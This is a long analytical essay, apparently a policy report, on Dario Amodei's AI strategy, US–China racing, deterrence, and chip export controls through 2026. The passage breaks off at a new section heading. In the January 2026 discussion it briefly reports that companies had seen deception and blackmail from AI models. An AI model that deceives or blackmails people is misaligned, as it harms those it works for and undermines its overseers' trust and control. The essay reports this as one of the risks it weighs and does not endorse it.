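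Tegmark wanted governments to encourage "tool AI" instead of AGI. He used the term for controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Companies would have to prove that a system was safe before releasing it, with numerical guarantees like those for jet engines. In his view, the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, because an uncontrollable AGI would remove both governments from power. They could then press other countries to do the same.

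One reply is that racing can make sense even if it is very dangerous. If China is going to build AGI anyway, the danger of losing control remains even if the United States holds back. China would then be taking that risk for everyone, and would get the AGI if it stayed under control.

A toy calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that controlled AGI is worth 1 in democratic hands and 0.2 in authoritarian hands, a world where nobody builds AGI for now is worth 0.8, and a loss of control is worth 0. Suppose also that democracies are certain to win if they race, and that the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds AGI.

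| Risk of losing control | Value of racing | Value of holding back if the rival builds AGI anyway | Racing is better if the chance that the rival builds it anyway is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | Anything, even zero |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 | Above about 43% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.02 | Above about 90% |

The values are made up, and a reader who thinks a permanent dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction, or that waiting for AGI does little harm, could reasonably change them. But they still illustrate that racing is clearly the better choice when the risk is low, while at high risk the decision depends on what the rival would do. The argument that "it's a suicide race" therefore doesn't settle the question by itself.

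The calculation also favors racing because it assumes that a race doesn't increase the risk of losing control and that the rival's choice doesn't depend on what democracies do. Tegmark denied both assumptions. He could also cite *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which modeled the American and Chinese pursuit of AGI as a series of strategic moves and found that shared existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

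Tegmark's alternative also has weaknesses. He defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so his proposal depends on knowing which systems people can control. This is easy to judge for a program that predicts protein structures but hard for a general assistant. A government could also impose strict rules on commercial products while pursuing AGI in a secret military program. And if computing keeps getting cheaper, people might eventually be able to develop AGI in small private data centers, which no government could police without very intrusive surveillance.

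In January 2026, Amodei considered losing control of AI a real risk but not the likely outcome. He thought arguments that AI will inevitably seek power rest on hidden assumptions, such as that a model pursues one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers had found models to be "vastly more psychologically complex", with many humanlike motivations learned from human writing. But he conceded that models are unpredictable and hard to control, that companies had already seen deception and blackmail from them, and that training is "more an art than a science". His position falls well short of the plan Tegmark had asked for.

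Amodei had a better answer to the charge that racing leaves no time for safety. If chip controls slowed China by a few years, he wrote, democracies would have a "buffer" that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024, but Amodei's proposal that year was to use the lead to gain military superiority. A coalition can't use the same months for both, because slowing down to check that its systems are safe shrinks its lead, and with it the military advantage that is supposed to get rivals to negotiate.

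### Whether rivals would bargain or retaliate

Even if the AI stays under control, a rival that believes it is about to fall permanently behind has a reason to act first. This idea is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could dominate them if it kept control of the technology and endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, and could escalate from spying to cyberattacks that quietly ruin training runs, and finally to bombing data centers. The three called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction",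 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Because each side could sabotage the other, neither would dare make a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to stay economically and militarily competitive with China and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they expected rivals to sabotage the kind of bid Amodei describes in his third step, in which a coalition openly seeks "robust military superiority" through AI.

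RAND researchers soon disputed this. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, examined MAIM and its implications for policy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, summarizes their objections:

- The threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.
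- Neither side is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which an attack would be due.
- A country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the attack, so the threat would not deter it from racing.
- The doctrine would be deeply destabilizing.

The first objection is strong against bombing but weaker against covert sabotage, because an attacker can corrupt one important training run or steal the finished model without destroying every data center. The third objection assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. Amodei's strategy depends on the same assumption, which Frelinger and Mueller doubt.

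Together, the objections seriously weaken the case for MAIM as a way of keeping the peace, but they do little to support the entente strategy. Amodei's strategy requires rivals to accept their inferiority, but the RAND researchers argue only that threats of sabotage won't reliably prevent a bid for dominance. A frightened government might still attack at a bad moment, on poor intelligence, and that risk is part of what makes the situation unstable.

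Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence make this worse. He wrote that democracies can't be sure their nuclear weapons would protect them against a country of geniuses under Chinese control. Chinese leaders could say the same about one under American control, and might also decide that the stakes were too high to take the risk.

The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a fairly close historical test of whether a rival will accept such a bargain. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed to hand atomic energy over to an international authority and eventually give up its bombs, provided that other countries accepted inspections and gave up trying to build their own. This offer was arguably more generous than Amodei's, since the leader would have given up its weapons too. The Soviet Union still rejected it, partly because it didn't trust the United States to keep its side of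 the deal, and tested its first bomb in 1949.

Powerful AI might offer more than nuclear energy did. If joining the coalition would let China cure most cancers, its government would face pressure at home to join. But it would have to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits after China had stopped competing, and it would have no way to enforce the deal.

Nonzero, a newsletter about international affairs, called the entente strategy "completely bonkers", while granting that Amodei's concern about authoritarianism was sincere. Amodei has since become less hopeful about bargaining. In January 2026 he described himself as a skeptic about most international cooperation on AI, with a partial exception for bioweapons, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". He wrote that he didn't see how democracies could persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing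 AI, since no agreement could be enforced, and that the coalition's task was now to "contain them".

Anthropic was more open to talks in May 2026, when it published two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, the United States tightens export controls, keeps its lead in computing power and sets the rules. The company thought democracies would also be most likely to engage China successfully on safety in this scenario. This hope is more modest than the grand bargain of 2024, because China could agree to some safety measures without giving up the competition.

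### Limits on what democracies may do with AI

The coalition Amodei described in 2024 would have the most powerful military technology in the world. He wrote little about what might stop its governments from using this technology against their own people. He admitted that the struggle between democracy and autocracy would continue inside each country, but was fairly optimistic about it. He suggested that AI could make courts more impartial, help people claim public benefits and monitor the police for violations of rights.

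Racing for AGI could itself weaken democratic checks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants decided how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its traditional processes. Belief in a first-mover advantage, which makes the entente strategy seem necessary, can therefore also lead officials to bypass the procedures that keep a democracy accountable.

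In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described four tools that could help a government seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda, and AI that advises on strategy, which he called a "virtual Bismarck". He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centers, and finally AI companies, including his own.

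Amodei worried about democracies because dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. A drone army would need very few people. Laws can also fall behind the technology. Amodei thought it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places. In the past, nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

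Amodei still wanted democracies to have AI weapons and compared them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argued that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He entirely ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people. He was less strict about autonomous weapons and strategic advice because democracies might need both for defense, but he asked for "extreme care" and oversight beyond the executive branch. Anthropic later came into conflict with the Pentagon over similar limits.

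Amodei hoped that these limits would become an international taboo, and suggested that some uses of AI for repression should count as crimes against humanity. He also said autocracy might become unacceptable, as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. In that case, China's leaders would have little to bargain over, because no deal could let them stay in power.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work. The goal was consistent, since Amodei still wanted a democratic coalition to have the strongest AI. But his 2024 argument was mostly about who should hold that power, and the later essay also argued for limits on how they use it.

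Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, didn't think this went far enough. It accused Amodei of holding a "shockingly simplistic" view in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and of helping to arm the US military under a president who had just invaded another country. Amodei had partly answered this by writing that safeguards were already eroding in some democracies, but he didn't explain what the coalition should do if its most powerful member were one of them.

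### The June 2026 essay on regulation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed writing some of his limits into law. He argued that governments should ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and that courts, legislatures and senior officers should oversee weapons meant for foreign enemies, perhaps through an off switch that a judge could control. He also wanted Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, and anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

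In 2024 and 2025 Amodei had thought it too early for binding rules on AI companies and had mainly supported laws requiring them to disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent experts would test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he believed had proved that AI was now a matter of national security.

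Amodei returned to the coalition in the last part of the essay and set conditions for membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he had proposed for the United States. Less democratic countries could join if they met the standards, and he hoped the whole world would eventually do so.

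These conditions improve on the 2024 version, in which a country only had to support the coalition's strategy. A dictatorship could have done that while using its share of the technology to watch its own citizens. But the standards still have no enforcer. Amodei wrote that every member would keep "full authority over its own affairs", and he described no way to suspend a member that broke the rules. The coalition could threaten to cut off a small country's chips, but it could hardly do so to the United States, which is home to the leading chip designer and most of the leading labs.

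The Decoder, a technology news site, read the essay as Cold War logic and noted that it presented the state as both protector and possible tyrant. In 2024, Amodei had mainly cast foreign governments as the possible tyrants.

### The September 2026 essay on pacing

Amodei changed his position most on speed. In January 2026, he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was possible, using the time gained through chip controls. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He explained that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up.

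Amodei still wanted the coalition to keep its lead. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The plan is close to the "buffer" of January, with China held back so that democracies have room to slow down. But the first step of the 2024 strategy included "scaling quickly", and Amodei now thought that scaling too quickly was one of the main dangers. On that point he had moved a long way toward Tegmark, though he still wanted to build powerful AI, while Tegmark wanted to wait until someone could show how to control it.

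China's commerce ministry rejected the essay as a Cold War script. Its public statement doesn't reveal what Chinese leaders would accept in private, especially if they fell far behind. Still, the reaction was predictable, because Amodei was asking for restraint at home and a tighter blockade of China at the same time, and Beijing had little reason to see that restraint as a concession.

Some Western critics thought the plan gave China too much, including Leavy (2026), who argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing American AI development would help China. This objection is serious if China is only months behind, but weaker if chip controls can keep it several years behind. The case for slowing down therefore depends on the same controls as the case for racing.

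In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure was creating a race to the bottom but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favorably to the plan, which shows that rival companies could at least agree on it in principle, but not that they would slow down without a law forcing them to.

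## Amodei's January 2025 case for chip export controls

Amodei's entente strategy of October 2024 mentioned chips only briefly, but in January 2025 he made them the main subject of two texts. The first was an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* on January 6, two weeks before Trump took office. Amodei wrote it with Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2021, who now chaired the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Amodei published the second, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, at the end of the month, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models for less money.

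### An appeal to the incoming administration

In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) predicted that powerful AI, as Amodei defined it, would likely arrive by 2027. If the United States and its allies led, they could expect breakthroughs in medicine and energy, and AI "could also extend American military pre-eminence". Otherwise, another country, most likely China, could overtake them economically and militarily. *Machines of Loving Grace* had called for a coalition of democracies to hold military superiority, but the 2025 article described that superiority as American, which suited its intended reader.

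The two men also appealed to that reader by welcoming Trump's plans to build more energy infrastructure and cut regulation, and by tracing the controls back to his first term. His first administration had mostly targeted the Chinese company Huawei and chipmaking machines, however, and Biden's wrote the first general limits on AI chips in 2022.

Amodei and Pottinger complained mainly about a loophole that let Chinese companies use shell companies to set up data centers in countries that could still import advanced American chips. They wanted chip exports to such countries to require verifiable security standards for data centers and a promise not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and to keep the largest data centers in the United States and its closest partners. These were fairly ordinary administrative requests, although the two men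 ended their op-ed by warning that "security, prosperity and freedoms" were at stake.

They answered the objection that foreign buyers would simply switch to Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend chips were much weaker than Nvidia's, they wrote, and there were no noteworthy Ascend clusters outside China, which suggested that Huawei could not even meet demand at home. They cited the head of ASML, who expected China to lag 10 to 15 years behind the West in high-end chipmaking.

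### The arithmetic of DeepSeek's training costs

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the base model for R1, at about $6 million, while American companies were spending billions on AI. Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after R1 came out. If a Chinese lab needed so little money, perhaps chips no longer mattered much and the export controls had failed.

Amodei's reply starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as labs spend more on training them. New ideas and better hardware make the same performance cheaper each year. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone made training about 1.68 times more efficient each year. By 2025 he guessed that the overall gain was about fourfold a year.

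He then judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the best American models on this curve, so an American lab could have matched it with half the spending. A year of normal progress cuts the cost to a quarter, and V3's lower quality halves it again, so a model that cost an eighth as much as year-old American ones would have been on trend.

Amodei's calculation allowed for a full year of falling costs, which favored his conclusion. Elsewhere in the essay, he compared V3 to American models only seven to ten months older. At a fourfold annual decline, costs fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. After accounting for the difference in quality, V3 should have cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than those models. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, Sonnet cost five times as much as V3, so his conclusion still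 holds with the shorter gap.

The factors of four and two are Amodei's guesses, and nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost. But the popular comparison between $6 million and billions is flawed under any plausible numbers, because it compares the cost of one training run with whole company budgets. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American labs had only two or three times as many.

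Amodei was less impressed by R1 than by V3. DeepSeek made R1 by adding a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reasoning to correct answers. Labs were spending so little on this stage that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and many companies could afford that. He expected fewer companies to compete once this stage cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

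If DeepSeek's progress was on trend, it is unclear why it would make export controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as Amodei argued. His best reason is that a Chinese company was the first to achieve the expected savings, which had never happened before and which made China a more serious competitor.

He also wrote that DeepSeek was not much more short of resources than American labs. Three weeks earlier, he and Pottinger had argued that the controls were working because the head of a leading Chinese AI firm called the chip embargo his main obstacle. Both statements can be true if the shortage only starts to limit Chinese labs at the next scale of training, and Amodei did expect the chip gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers. In that case, though, DeepSeek is weak evidence that the controls had worked so far. Amodei pointed out that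 without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s instead of a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. So the controls had left DeepSeek with worse chips, but had not kept it away from the frontier.

### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei's larger argument is about that next scale:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
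2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China's own chips can't compete any time soon, so it needs American ones.
4. Only well-enforced export controls can stop it from getting them.

Amodei argued that if the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, making the world unipolar. If they failed, China would have it too, and the world would be bipolar.

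The fourth step requires that nobody can smuggle chips on this scale. At $1 billion for 50,000 chips, a million cost about $20 billion. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, which buys about half a million chips. In a later case, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. This is well above the $1 billion he thought smugglers could hide, but prosecutors found out about it.

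Instead of smuggling chips, a Chinese company can rent them in a Malaysian data center. Amodei and Pottinger had warned about foreign data centers in the op-ed, but Amodei didn't mention them in his essay.

Amodei did not expect a bipolar world to stay balanced. Even with equally good AI, he wrote, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses. Its large industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything". This argument complicates his hope of winning through AI. If industrial capacity would decide a contest between two countries with equal AI, it would also matter a lot when their AI is unequal, and China would still have that capacity in a unipolar world.

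The fourfold annual fall in costs also weakens the first step. Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the demand for chips, because labs put the savings into smarter models. That holds at the frontier, but "smarter than almost all humans" is a fixed level, and the number of chips needed to reach it keeps falling. Suppose it takes 2 million chips at the start of 2027. At Amodei's rate, it would take 500,000 at the start of 2028 and 125,000 at the start of 2029. Before the end of 2029, a fleet the size of DeepSeek's in January 2025 would be enough.

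The best defense of Amodei's argument is that a country with 50,000 chips could run far fewer copies of the model than a country with millions. This gap would also limit what a country could do with a stolen model. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately, but conceded that they probably wouldn't have enough computing power to compete.

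### Whether a temporary lead would become a durable one

On Amodei's figures, the unipolar world would last a few years unless the leader used that time to pull further ahead. He thought the leader might do so, writing that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In the op-ed, he and Pottinger had been more confident, predicting that AI gains would "likely compound" and that whoever advanced most in the next four years would be much stronger for decades.

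Three months earlier, in footnote 10 of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had played down this effect. The footnote doesn't quite contradict the later essay, because he still expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly and only its effect on the rest of science to level off.

An American lead in models could therefore last, or even grow, while the practical advantage of having the smarter model shrank. But a lead in models isn't enough to support the unipolar argument, which is about a commanding lead "on the global stage" and not just in AI. Slow experiments and construction would hold back the leader as much as a rival with somewhat worse AI.

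Amodei's cost estimate also gives a rough idea of how many years ahead the United States would be without compounding. If the United States has R times as much compute as China, both countries' compute grows by a factor of g each year, and efficiency gains reach both at the same time, then American labs' effective compute grows by a factor of 4g a year. China trails by the time that effective compute takes to grow by a factor of R, which is log R / log 4g years.

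| American compute compared with Chinese | China's lag if compute stays constant | China's lag if both sides' compute triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 11 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months |
| 25 to 1 | 28 months | 16 months |

The first ratio matches the shares of the world's largest AI supercomputers that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues reported for the two countries. Anthropic cites the second as an estimate of the American advantage if Washington tightens its controls. The third, also from Anthropic, compares Nvidia's planned output for 2026 with Huawei's, and would apply only if China had to rely entirely on Huawei.

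Anthropic's hope in 2026 was to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". In the table, a ratio of 11 to 1 produces roughly that lead without self-improving AI. The lead would last for decades only if efficiency gains stopped spreading from one country to the other. Anthropic expects something like this, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and so find more improvements, and because models increasingly do the research themselves. But even in its optimistic scenario, in which the lead is growing, China gets the capabilities of 2028's American models in 2029 or 2030.

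Self-improving AI, which Amodei mentioned only in passing, has since become central to the policy debate. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts it "at the heart" of the argument over whether the United States should bargain with China over technology controls or enforce them strictly.

### Preventing Chinese military dominance

In a footnote to the DeepSeek essay, Amodei wrote that he didn't want to deny China, or any other authoritarian country, the benefits of AI for science, medicine and quality of life. The goal was "to prevent them from gaining military dominance". That aim is more defensive than extending American military pre-eminence, though export controls serve both.

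Chip controls can't separate military from civilian uses. A data center with too few chips to train a model that designs weapons also has too few to train an equally capable model that designs drugs. China could still import the drugs or buy access to American models, though not from Anthropic. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that the company barred use from China and, since September, had also turned away companies anywhere that were majority-owned by Chinese entities. Anthropic has security reasons for these restrictions, but they make Amodei's promise of shared benefits harder to keep.

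Amodei used the defensive version again in February 2025, in a statement Anthropic published on the AI Action Summit in Paris. He wrote that democracies had to lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI "to establish global military dominance". He also thought the chip supply chain deserved much more attention. But he did not mention China or American pre-eminence, which would have been harder for an international audience to accept.

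He called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it had also neglected AI's security risks and its effects on jobs. He wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans and to help measure the dangers, including with outside evaluators. He also warned that people could lose control of AI. He had left this danger out of both January texts, which gave no sign that he thought AI might be dangerous in American hands too.

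In an interview that month, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, asked him how he had gone from worrying about races to supporting export controls. Amodei replied that the two were not really opposed. He said he still worried about a race, particularly one in which the United States and China were equally matched.

### Chinese chipmaking, scarcity and Anthropic's interests

When the essay appeared, Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"* noted that some critics feared controls would backfire by speeding up China's own technology. If China learns to make good chips sooner because it can't buy them, the United States gains a few years but loses influence later.

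Anthropic replied in 2026 that Beijing had begun its big chip programs years before the controls, and that Chinese companies were still far behind. China couldn't mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and it lacked ASML's most advanced machines. According to one analysis, Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, with the percentage falling because Nvidia's output was growing faster than Huawei's.

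This shows that China would have tried anyway, but the controls may still have made a difference. They removed Chinese chipmakers' strongest foreign competitor from much of the Chinese market. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that domestic chips had cornered that market by August 2026. But lifting the controls might not have changed this, because Beijing could have protected its chipmakers itself. When Washington allowed sales of a better Nvidia chip in 2026, Beijing held back most of them.

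A shortage of chips might also make Chinese labs more inventive. Amodei denied that this explained DeepSeek's results, because he thought the company had plenty of chips and very talented engineers. He expected American labs to adopt any of its improvements that they hadn't already found, and to get more out of them because they had more chips. Anthropic later added that labs need compute to discover efficiencies. This is probably true of most research, but engineers who are short of chips may still look harder for ways to save them.

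Finally, Amodei runs a company that competes with the labs he wants to restrict. He wrote that he didn't see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but Anthropic still gains if Chinese models get worse. Supporting restrictions also goes against some of Anthropic's interests. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing Chinese-owned customers. This makes Amodei's sincerity more believable, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because Anthropic could make up for the lost revenue if its Chinese rivals fell behind in other markets.

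### American chip decisions since 2025

The new administration seemed receptive at first. In the week the essay came out, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that he was concerned about DeepSeek and suggested stronger export controls, Maginative reported. But the administration changed course several times after that.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips |
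| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license to sell the H20 to China, which stops sales |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume, in exchange for 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to review H200 applications case by case |
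| November 2026 | The department restricts Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad; Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China |

In his essay Amodei had called for a ban on the H20, and one was in force for about three months. The later reversal extended to the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing performance. Amodei called the decision "crazy" in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The comparison doesn't fit his own argument very well, because a single nuclear weapon is dangerous, while by his account AI chips become decisive only in the millions.

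The H200 licenses could have brought China close to that number. The US government approved ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, or about a million in total if all ten had the same allowance. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

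Few of these chips reached the mainland. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. In November, Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for only about 120,000 chips at $20,000 each. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or there were fewer of them than Reuters' sources thought.

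Amodei had called export controls "the only thing that can prevent China from getting millions of chips", but in 2026 the Chinese government itself did much to keep those chips out. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. In mid-November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She didn't say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

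The same week, the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting the loophole that Amodei and Pottinger had described almost two years earlier. Its export control bureau, BIS (2026), presented the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies and others from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that it will provide companies based in China with more than the computing power of roughly 760 H200s, which is far too little to train a leading model. Data centers that already exceed that limit have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally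 repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue the following year, according to Technopolis News. Some of the lost revenue would have come from customers with no link to China, but the forecast suggests how large the foreign route had become. Even the low estimate is more than twice the $20 billion that a million chips cost at 2025 prices. Nobody had to hide this trade, because the old controls covered chip sales but not remote access to chips.

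### The gap between American and Chinese models

In January 2025, Amodei thought DeepSeek-V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026, Anthropic cited estimates that the best Chinese models were "at least several months" behind. Two months later, it warned that Chinese companies were closing the gap rapidly, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, and *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) judged that it was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. These estimates are loose, but none suggests that the gap had widened.

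Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that one Chinese company had joined three to five American ones at or near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there depended on getting far more chips. Chinese labs have stayed close, even though Anthropic itself thinks the American advantage in compute has grown.

Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese labs evade the controls. It cited government and press reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models in Southeast Asian data centers. If so, Chinese labs have much more compute than Huawei's output alone would provide. That would support Amodei's belief that compute matters, but it would also mean that the controls had large gaps.

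Anthropic also blames distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had done this. By 2026 Anthropic was accusing Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models. Distillation weakens his argument more than smuggling does, because chip controls don't stop anyone from asking a model questions. If followers can copy much of what the leader learns, the leader's advantage doesn't compound. Anthropic answers that distillation also takes compute, so a lower limit on China's chips would make it less effective.

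On Amodei's cost estimate, a fivefold advantage in compute gives a lead of only 8 to 14 months. A lead of several months is therefore not far from what we would expect from scaling alone, even if nobody cheats, so it may need less explanation than Anthropic thinks.

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI has also moved back slightly. In the DeepSeek essay he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and in the Paris statement he added that it would almost certainly come by 2030. In a June 2026 essay he thought it likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which points to mid-2027 or mid-2028. That essay also called for tighter controls and backed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step. If powerful AI arrives on that schedule and China is still only several months behind, the unipolar world will last less than a year.

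## What the labs asked Washington for in March 2025

Five weeks after Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, Anthropic sent the White House a list of requests. OpenAI and Google sent theirs a week later. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public which "priority actions" should go into Trump's AI Action Plan, and 8,755 comments arrived by the deadline of March 15, 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Because the labs were all answering the same question from the same office, their answers are easier to compare than their leaders' essays. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, pointed out that their requests differed.

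### OpenAI's opening contrast

Lehane (2025) opened OpenAI's 15-page submission with a line from Trump's executive order of January 23, but left out the word "AI". The order aimed to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which the submission shortened to America's "global dominance".

Lehane added that the American industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wrote that the right plan could ensure that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Altman had described the same two futures in his 2024 op-ed, but Lehane named the CCP where Altman had warned of authoritarian nations and movements in general.

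He also promised "freedom of intelligence", meaning the freedom to use and benefit from AGI. He thought autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" both threatened it. His sentence thus treats dictators and American regulators as threats to the same freedom. In a public summary that day, OpenAI (2025) kept the sentence but replaced "AGI" with "AI as it advances".

Lehane, writing for OpenAI, listed four advantages that China had in the race. It could marshal resources quickly, and it could use its Belt and Road program of foreign lending and construction to spread Chinese AI. The other two depended on what American and European lawmakers might do, since China could benefit from AI laws in American states and from copyright rules in democratic countries.

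### Relief from state laws

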